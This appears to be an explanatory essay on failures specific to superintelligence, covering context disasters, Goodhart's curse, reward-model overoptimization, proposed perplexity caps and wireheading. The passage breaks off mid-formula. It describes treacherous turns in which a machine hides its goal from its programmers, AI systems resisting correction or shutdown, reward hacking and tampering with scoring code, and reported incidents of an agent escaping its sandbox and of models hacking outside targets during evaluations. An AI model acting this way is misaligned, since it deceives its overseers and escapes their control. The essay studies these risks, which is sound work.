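# Failures that only a superintelligence could have, and what they mean for the risk of human extinction

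## What would count as a failure that only a superintelligence can have?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but people study the prospect partly because it might lead to human extinction.

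Most of that worry is about a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. The standard example is a "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. A smaller literature covers faults that come with great intelligence or size and that no weaker machine would have. A system might reason its way to dropping its goal, or lose the goal while rewriting its own code. Such faults could kill people who had survived every earlier danger, and tests on today's systems might not reveal them in advance. They could also reduce the danger, because a machine that breaks down early may never be able to harm anyone.

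### How much more intelligent?

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which a superintelligence must outperform people by a wide margin in virtually every domain of interest. This excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could only play chess. The definition gives no number for "a wide margin", and writers have chosen very different ones.

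Chalmers uses "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He keeps "AI++", or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how fast AI will improve, has a much lower bar: the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans need only be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, written mostly at Google DeepMind, compare the machine with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) any margin will do,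 so long as the machine beats every mix of skills that a firm made up only of people could reach. American federal agencies, meanwhile, have instructions to write "super intelligence" for all AI, under an order of September 2026 that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. (The legal definitions of AI stay as they were, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out.)

These bars are far apart, and people arguing about superintelligence often don't say which one their argument requires. A common reply is that a superintelligence would notice and repair any flaw in its own reasoning. This is fairly plausible for a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but much less plausible for a system somewhat better than the best engineers, who write bugs they cannot find. Frightening claims also depend on the bar. For example, a machine that can simulate other minds in fine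 detail is probably near the top of the range. Systems could spend a long time near the bottom. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years, which leaves 40 percent for a slower climb or none.

A superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that no amount of intelligence removes: signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, many experiments cannot be sped up, and some mathematical questions cannot be answered by any procedure. They also describe a theoretical ceiling called Universal AI, an agent that would have the best possible average performance over all computable tasks but that no computer can run exactly.

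As of December 2026, AI surpasses people in parts of mathematics and is uneven elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. They also cite the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet they find clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. No existing system comes near the higher bars, so evidence about failures at those levels has to be indirect, from theory or from trends among weaker systems.

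### Would a weaker system have the same problem?

A scale-specific failure is one that a system has because it is so intelligent or so large, and that a weaker system of the same design would not have. If the weaker system would also have the failure, the problem may still be serious, but engineers can encounter it early, while the damage is small, and learn from it.

Many alarming stories about AI describe failures that less capable systems could also have. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) includes a case in which a stray atomic decay flips a single bit in the description of an AI's goal. This can happen in any computer, though the consequences would be worse in a planet-wide system. Ordinary software bugs partly meet the criterion. Simpler systems have them too, but the number of internal states a system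 can be in grows so fast with its complexity that, past some size, nobody can test it properly.

"The same design" is a loose phrase, because a system a thousand times more capable than today's would probably work differently inside. The comparison keeps the goal and the basic method fixed and increases the ability, as when the same chess program plays better on a faster computer.

The failures that do pass fall into three groups, according to what the extra scale contributes.

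**Greater ability can expose a flaw in the goal.** Suppose a machine is built to make people happy and measures its success by counting smiles. Turchin and Denkenberger take this example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak version of the machine can raise the count only by pleasing people, so its makers are content. A strong enough version can cover the universe with printed smiles, which are easier to make and require no people. The weak version has the same flaw, but the flaw leads to failure only when the machine can raise the count without pleasing anyone.

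**Some failures require an ability that lesser minds lack**, such as modelling other minds, rewriting one's own code or questioning one's own goals. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that works through David Hume's argument that observing how the world is cannot establish how it ought to be. The AI concludes that its own goal is arbitrary, and stops. A thermostat can't fail this way because it can't consider its goal. It is less clear that a superintelligence would. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the risk was greatest for designs that can modify their own goals, and a system that simply ranks outcomes by its goal has no obvious need to find the goal justified. Today's chatbots can already explain Hume's argument when asked and then continue working as before.

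**Some failures come from an AI's size, number of copies or reach.** An AI spread across a galaxy could not send orders to its distant parts faster than light. If robots on a far expedition turned against it, the order to shut them down might arrive thousands of years too late. A less intelligent system of that size would have the same trouble, and human empires had a mild form of it when orders travelled by ship. The failure still counts as scale-specific because only a very capable system would grow so large. Copies could cause trouble over much shorter distances. Genewein and colleagues note that engineers can duplicate an AI together with its memories. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a self-improving AI that builds a successor, tests it, decides to shut it down and meets resistance.

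### Breaking, and succeeding at the wrong thing

A fairly good way to tell a breakdown from a success at the wrong thing is to check whether the system fails at its own goal. The smile machine does very well by the measure its makers gave it, and only people are harmed. The machine that stops after working through Hume's argument fails by its own standard as well as its makers'. Turchin and Denkenberger draw a similar distinction in their table, which has one column for an AI's errors and bugs and others for an AI whose goals do not match people's. Some cases fit partly in both categories. The revolt of the distant robots is a breakdown for the centre and perhaps a success for each robot. In wireheading, a system takes over its own measure of success and gets a perfect score without doing anything.

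A few terms make the difference more exact. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a system can prefer the outcome with the higher number. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the system compares them by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

expected utility of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability × utility)

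*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives an example of this innocent-looking rule leading to strange behavior. A machine has the goal of making 32 paperclips. Suppose success is worth 1 and anything else 0. After making and counting the paperclips, the machine is 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.999. A second count would raise its confidence to 99.99 percent, a gain of only 0.0009. If counting has no downside for the machine and no other action offers a larger gain, it keeps counting and gathers more resources to count with. It does this without any malfunction, because its modest-sounding goal includes no point at which to stop.

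A system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The smile and paperclip machines are both misaligned. A weapon that works as its murderous owner intends is not, though it may kill as many people.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system might not see paperclips as a silly thing to care about. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. He allows some exceptions: a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström 2018) examines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, as one challenge. If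 grasping those facts were enough to motivate any mind to act on them, high intelligence might lead to good behaviour. Bostrom's answer is that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. That seems right, but it shows only that such a system is possible, not that people are likely to build one.

Bostrom's other claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that a wide range of final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to survive, because it can't make them if it no longer exists. It has reason to resist changes to its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not serve the present one. It also has reason to acquire matter and energy, which help with nearly any goal. But these reasons depend on circumstances. Bostrom notes that a system without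 efficient technology for gathering resources may find expansion not worth the effort, and that equally powerful rivals would complicate its choices in ways he did not claim to understand. The drive for unlimited resources therefore depends partly on how capable the system is, and a goal that produces modest behaviour in a weak system can lead a strong one to send out a wave of spacecraft to colonise space.

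### From narrow AI to a galaxy-wide system

Turchin and Denkenberger sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency causes them: people's, the AI's, several parties' at once, or nobody's. The table below lists their levels, with one or two of their examples for each. A "singleton" is an AI that has taken over the Earth and has no serious rival.

| Level | Stage | Example of a catastrophe |
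|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Systems of the present day (2018) | An accident in critical infrastructure |
| Narrow AI | Robotic brains, as in drones and home robots | A wrong command to a robot army |
| Young AI | Human-level AI at the start of self-improvement | Robots replace people |
| Young AI | The moment it turns on its makers | It kills people to gain world domination |
| Young AI | Still in confinement after turning | It stages a catastrophe in order to escape |
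| Young AI | Loose on the internet, in hiding | It uses people's atoms as material |
| Mature AI | Singleton | A paperclip maximizer; a system that halts |
| Mature AI | Galactic AI | Late-stage philosophical problems; an attack by an alien AI |

They use "catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or the end of civilisation, so not every entry would kill everyone. Their dates are outdated. They relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and they tentatively dated the singleton to 2100. The order of the rows does not depend on those dates.

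In the middle rows, a young AI is only slightly above human level, and its owners or a rival AI may shut it down at any time. It therefore acts mainly to survive, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect a paperclip maximizer, a smile maximizer and a truly benevolent system to act in almost the same way at this stage. Their final goals begin to shape the world only once they have the power to pursue them, so scale-specific failures are concentrated in the last two rows.

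Turchin and Denkenberger thought researchers had neglected risks from both early and late stages of AI. They worried most about viruses built on narrow AI and about early-stage AI, partly because those dangers are nearer in time, but they found that researchers had also paid little attention to the risk of a late-stage AI halting. In their view, public debate focused on job losses and the paperclip maximizer, with little discussion of risks between or beyond those extremes. Most people in AI safety gave little thought to wars between AIs because they expected a single AI to improve so fast that it would have no rivals. Other risks had become "orphaned", meaning that someone had once described them but researchers later neglected them because of fashion or a quarrel between research camps.

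The two authors accepted that a neglected risk can still be small. They expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of them, gained global power. They expected it to fall after that, because they thought a late halt was improbable. They gave no numbers and left the relative probabilities to later work. But they also argued that the harm from a halt grows with the system's power, since everything the system runs would stop with it. A late failure can kill only people who are still alive, so it adds to the risk of extinction only in futures where the AI got through its early stages without killing everyone. Those are probably mostly futures in which its makers got its goals roughly right.

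## Why might a flaw stay hidden until a system is far more intelligent?

Developers who believe they got a system's goals roughly right mostly believe it because they have watched the system behave well while it was still weak enough to correct. In *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky argues that this is poor evidence of how the system will behave once it is far more intelligent. A "context disaster" happens when an AI that is beneficial in one set of conditions becomes harmful after the conditions change, although nothing inside it has broken.

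Yudkowsky compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. A thousand random draws let someone predict, with a known margin of error, what the next ball from that barrel will probably be, but they guarantee nothing about a second barrel. He accepts that the draws may still be informative if the two barrels are alike, so the dispute is about how alike a weak AI and a strong one are in the respects that matter. He sorts his reasons for doubt into three classes, which he calls "more options, more problems", the "treacherous turn" and "revving into the red".

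### A wider choice of actions

"More options, more problems" covers cases like the smile-counting machine, whose goal is best met by a good action when it has few options and by a terrible one when it has many. In Yudkowsky's longer version of that story, the machine discovers that tickling people produces smiles, and the programmers notice and change its goal to exclude tickling, as real makers probably would. Later it learns that heroin makes people "happy" by its definition. The programmers had blocked one expression of the flaw without removing the flaw. A goal that has needed many patches like this probably has more flaws, because people can only patch the options they think of.

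Let V be the value of an outcome to people, with V = 0 if they never switch the machine on, and let U be the machine's utility function. During testing, the machine picks the action with the highest expected U from a small set, and that action has an expected V above 0. A context disaster occurs if the machine later chooses from a larger set in which the action with the highest expected U has an expected V below 0. U does not change, and the machine need not deceive anyone or even know that people would object.

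"Revving into the red" is a looser category. It covers parts of a system that start to behave strangely because they are computing more intensively. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a system gets much more computing power, and some of its internal processes become capable enough to make their own plans and try to take control of the whole system.

### Behaving well because it is weak

In the story, the machine remembers that the programmers changed its goal after the tickling. It now understands people well enough to predict that the programmers would change its goal again if it gave anyone heroin, which would mean far fewer smiles in the long run. So it gives nobody heroin, and behaves in whatever way the programmers will find most reassuring. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues the goal it had all along. Bostrom named this a *treacherous turn* in his book *Superintelligence*. It differs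 from the simpler case, where the programmers and the machine both expect a good outcome during testing, because the machine already knows that the programmers' expectation is wrong.

The philosopher John Danaher raised what he called the "safety test objection": makers could test an AI rigorously in a confined setting and release it only if it proved friendly. Yudkowsky replies with a story about a con man. Suppose that on Wednesday a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars, in a deal that would let a thief take ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you keep asking him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over. An honest man would do that, but so would a thief. The rule for updating on a passed test is:

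odds of honesty after the test = odds before × (chance that an honest system passes ÷ chance that a deceptive system passes)

If honest and deceptive systems both always pass, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes don't change the odds of honesty. But if a deceptive system has an independent 1% chance of failing each test, 500 clean passes raise those odds about 150-fold. The reply therefore works only if a deceptive system almost never fails a test.

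Danaher thought that accepting this reasoning would have a serious drawback, since it seems to mean that no amount of evidence could rule out treachery. He compared it to the view that smallpox and malaria might secretly serve a benevolent God's purposes. Yudkowsky finds the comparison weak because a con man has a simple, familiar reason to seem honest, while explanations of how malaria serves a good purpose are strained. He also limits his claim to outward behaviour, and accepts that a log of the machine's thoughts would be real evidence if it recorded the first intention to hide something. This concession is important because it makes a lot depend on how well people can monitor what goes on inside an AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

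A treacherous turn also requires the system to have goals that differ from its makers' and extend beyond the testing period, and to understand its makers well enough to fool them. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to hide its goals until testing ends.

### Picking the option that looks best

Even without any deception, a wider choice can do harm, and a small calculation gives some idea of how much. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. Suppose that every option has a true value, and that the system sees only a proxy for it:

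proxy = true value + error

Suppose the true value and the error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy, their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so if the system picks the option with the highest proxy out of ten, that proxy averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. The true value and the error vary equally, so on average half of this is true value, or 1.1. With a million options, the highest draw averages 4.86, which gives an average proxy of 6.9 and an average true value of 3.4.

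Yudkowsky calls this effect "Goodhart's Curse", because selecting for a high proxy also selects for options that the proxy overrates. Going from ten options to a million widens the gap between the proxy and the true value from 1.1 to 3.4. But the true value triples too, so people gain from the wider choice even though their measurements are further off. They still gain when measurement is much noisier. If the error has three times the standard deviation, only a tenth of the winning proxy is true value, yet the expected true value rises from about 0.5 to 1.5. In this form, Goodhart's Curse is a reason to expect the chosen option to be worse than it measured, but not to expect disaster.

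The shape of the error's distribution matters much more than the error's size. A normal distribution has *light tails*: extreme values become rare very quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so the occasional value is enormous. In the last column of this table, the true value is still normally distributed, but the error has a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), which looks much like a bell curve near the middle.

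| Number of options | Expected proxy, normal error | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

With a million options, the largest heavy-tailed error is usually above 100, while the best true value is only about 5. The system then picks the option with the largest error, regardless of its true value, so it might as well have chosen at random.

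*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of those options falls back to the average of all options. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, their average true value rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit.

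It also matters whether an option's error is independent of its true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only middling options, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error, and all better options are measured perfectly. With enough options, the one that scores highest is still nearly always a middling one with a large error, because large errors are more common than excellent options. Such an option's true value cannot exceed 1, however many options there are.

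"Catastrophic" here means only that all the selecting achieves nothing, so whether anyone gets hurt depends on what an average option is like. For a chatbot choosing between replies, it is a mediocre reply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the average option is far worse for a very capable agent, because people value the present world highly and nearly all the states such an agent could bring about are worth almost nothing to them. Their example is a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot harmlessly falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random *goal* would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to fit that goal, and the result might look nothing like the world people know.

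Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed goal that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. To prevent this in such a capable agent, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the right limit on capability prevents the catastrophe while still giving valuable results. The proof gives a reason, missing from the selection calculation, why losing the gain could leave people much worse off than before. But its conditions are demanding, because the agent must maximise its goal fully and nobody may revise the goal after seeing what the agent does with it. The proof also doesn't cover goals that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues say their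 results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. That seems too strong as a prediction about real models, because a trained model may not maximise the measure its makers trained it on.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Researchers can observe a mild version of the problem in language models. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. Exploiting its mistakes is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

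The early work is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and defined the truth, and the proxy reward models learned from its judgements. As the training pushed harder on a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. A simple curve fits the results:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. If the curve still holds at larger distances, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance where it peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the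 same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the truth. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the problem.

The fall in the true score is a little puzzling. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed apart from one ambiguous result. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true score should have kept rising. The researchers suspect the errors are not independent, because an answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes may also be bad in ways people care about. They also could not rule out heavy tails, since they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

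Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of human feedback limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

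where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training allows. This law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. More feedback raises the ceiling only slowly: if K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues liken the task to picking the best of many normally distributed options with noisy information, which is close to the calculation above.

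These experiments are good evidence that optimizing for an imperfect proxy can help at first and then hurt, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The models were choosing text, the "true" quality of that text was usually another model's rating, and the harm was somewhat worse answers.

### One try, or many small steps

When a bridge falls down, engineers normally find out why and build the next one better. Yudkowsky thinks this will not work for an AI that is more intelligent than its makers, because after a bad enough design failure the AI may refuse to let anyone correct it. The makers would therefore have to find every fatal flaw in advance, including flaws that don't appear in any weaker version. People often describe this as humanity getting only one try at the dangerous level of intelligence.

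Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and others reply that many systems will come between today's models and a superintelligence, each somewhat more capable than the last, and that most flaws should appear in a milder form along the way. Before any AI can deceive people perfectly, some should try and get caught. OpenAI has moved towards this view. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company wants to learn safety from experience with current systems instead of planning for theoretical scenarios, and notes that this also fits its commercial strategy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought, one that treats AI as "normal technology" to which society will have time to adapt, and another about superintelligence.

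The heavy-tailed column of the table gives the reply some support. The expected true value falls from 0.8 to 0.35 before it reaches 0.03, so anyone who could measure true value at each step would have a warning. A treacherous system would give no such warning, because it would make the measured value look fine at every step.

Events in 2026 fit the reply fairly well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent got out of its training sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep it away from other systems, and that OpenAI responded in September by halting work on its strongest models, both training and testing. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Claude models that began hacking outside targets during evaluations, and a pause in Anthropic's riskiest training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026),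 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments were one cause of recent incidents. In each case a serious fault appeared while people could still stop the system and look for the cause. However, nobody can tell from the flaws that surface how many remain hidden, and a fix may remove only the symptom, as the ban on tickling did.

The claim that people get only "one try" is probably too strong for the whole process but about right for its last step. Some system will be the first that people would be unable to shut down, and nobody can test how it behaves in that position beforehand. Experience with its predecessor will help a lot if the two differ only slightly, but much less if ability jumps between them. One AI Futures Project forecaster thought a fast rise in ability was more likely than not, and such a rise would leave few generations of systems to learn from.

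### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

If each increase in ability can expose new flaws, one response is to limit ability until people can monitor the systems they already have. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI was becoming harder to understand and control and called for "extreme caution". On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

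The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the limit does not yet restrict anyone because it has no number and no enforcer.

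OpenAI did suggest *perplexity* as a yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Pachocki had proposed it a few days earlier and published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help that publishing the figures gave competitors.

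Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, when the model later practises tasks and gets feedback. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 on the index, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

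According to 凤凰网, the other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. A company could adjust its training, at almost no cost, to make the perplexity figure look worse while the model stayed just as able. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

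Pachocki had already acknowledged the gap over later training, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of its size. Among publicly downloadable models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doubts, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the pace of progress.

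In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a simple example of how to cheat the limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They favour the limit anyway, because it would give people more time and companies could improve the standard later. Their point about "overhang" is the most relevant to hidden flaws. While a cap holds, researchers keep discovering better training methods that nobody is allowed to use fully. If someone then lifts or breaks the cap, ability could jump almost to where it would have been without it, and people would lose the small steps on which Christiano's reply depends. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress in training methods.

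## Would a superintelligence tamper with its own measure of success?

Just as a company could game a perplexity limit, an AI that can reach its own measure of success could game that measure by wireheading. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy traces the term to experiments on rats in the 1950s. James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward area of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to get to it, and ignored food, water and sleep until they died.

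Wireheading is a special kind of reward hacking in which a system interferes with how its success is measured. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes it from the more familiar kind, in which the measure works as designed but captures the wrong thing, such as a count of smiles used to measure happiness. A better measure would fix the familiar kind, but preventing wireheading requires a measure that the system cannot control or would not try to control.

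The classic case in a machine is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. It could change its own rules of thumb, and it rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. On some mornings Lenat found that the program had shut itself off overnight. It had changed its standards to value "making no errors at all" as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved the problem by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko could not edit it.

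Eurisko was nowhere near human intelligence, so wireheading is not a failure that only a superintelligence could have. The claim specific to superintelligence is that Lenat's cure would no longer work.

### Menezes's argument that designed minds go quiet

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that every designed superintelligence will eventually fail the way Eurisko sometimes did. Its utility function has to be stored somewhere, and the system will at some point discover that it can change the function. Its makers can add protections, but Menezes thinks that a superintelligence can, by definition, find a way round them that no person would think of, such as manipulating someone into helping. Once it can rewrite the function, it does best by making the function return infinity whatever happens. No action could then raise its score, so the system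 has no reason to do anything more and becomes inert.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is a popular version of this idea. It holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function.

Menezes makes an exception for minds that evolve. Evolution's implicit goal is persistence, and any creature that rewrote itself into inertness would die out, so he expects an evolved superintelligence to put its own survival above everything else. A designed one is dangerous only between human level and the "protection limit", the level of intelligence needed to defeat the best protection people can build. Within that range, it is stuck with the goal it was given and might turn the solar system into paperclips. Above the limit, it rewrites itself and becomes inert. Paradoxically,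 by raising the limit, better protection makes the system dangerous over a wider range. Better protection also gives the system more opportunity to start an evolutionary process of its own before it becomes inert.

If Menezes is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine is mostly a danger to people who depend on it. But the "by definition" step is weak, because even a superintelligence has limits and might be unable to break a particular protection. A more basic problem is that the system might not want to rewrite its function.

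### Which function does the scoring?

Menezes illustrates the argument with a sliding puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The machine's utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they are not, where n is the number of steps taken. In his example the puzzle takes two steps to solve, so the best possible score is 98. He then also lets the machine rewrite its utility function so that it always returns infinity. Infinity is more than 98, so the machine rewrites the function instead of solving the puzzle.

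However, the infinite score comes from the new function, and the machine is still using the old one when it makes its choice. By the old function, the rewrite uses up a step and leaves the tiles out of order.

| Choice | Score by the current function | Score by the function in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle in two steps | 98 | 98 |
| Rewrite the function in one step, then stop | −1 | Infinity |

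A machine that scores possible futures by its current function compares 98 with −1 and solves the puzzle. Menezes's conclusion follows only if the machine scores each future by the function it would have in that future.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove general results of this kind. Their agents can make any change to themselves at any time. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an agent values a future by

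expected sum, over future steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^k × (utility at step k)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later steps. What happens next depends on how the agent applies this formula:

- A *hedonistic* agent uses the function it will have at each future step. Its best policy is to set its utility to a constant 1, which gives the highest total possible, 1/(1 − γ).
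- An *ignorant* agent uses its current function but assumes that it will go on acting as before, whatever it edits. It is indifferent to changing itself and may do itself damage by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current function and foresees how each edit would change its later behaviour. It makes only edits that are harmless by its original function.

In one of their examples, a chess program finds a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move and set its own utility to 1. The hedonistic version types the command, but the realistic version does not, because a successor that assigned every move the same utility would win fewer games. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend the same principle for systems that learn from rewards, which is to judge every plan by the present reward function. They do not expect protections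 around that function to hold as systems become more capable.

This is a good answer to Menezes, but it has two drawbacks. The realistic agent has to know what each edit will do, and Yampolskiy doubts that any real system could predict this reliably. Prediction errors would matter most for a system that rewrites itself many times. The realistic agent will also resist its makers if they try to correct a mistaken goal, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

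Even the hedonistic agent may keep acting, because once its utility is constant, every action scores the same and it has no more reason to stop than to do anything else. Everitt and colleagues think some agents of this sort would not care whether anyone shut them down, while others might care only about surviving so they could keep receiving perfect scores. They leave open which conditions would produce each kind of agent.

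### Wanting a signal, or wanting something in the world

A system can also corrupt the information that goes into its utility function without changing the function. The proof about realistic agents does not cover this. The chess program that would not edit its utility function might still alter the chessboard software to report wins, if it values the report itself.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

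observed reward = d(true reward)

where d stands for whatever happens to the signal on its way to the agent. If nobody interferes, d leaves the number as it is. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1 at all times, d turns every number into 1.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations in this way. Bill Hibbard restates their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Suppose that an agent puts probability P on the box's existence, that the box would give it a reward of 1 at every step, and that honest work brings an average of r, which is less than 1. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). A little algebra shows that the agent will prefer the box once

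P > 1/(2 − r)

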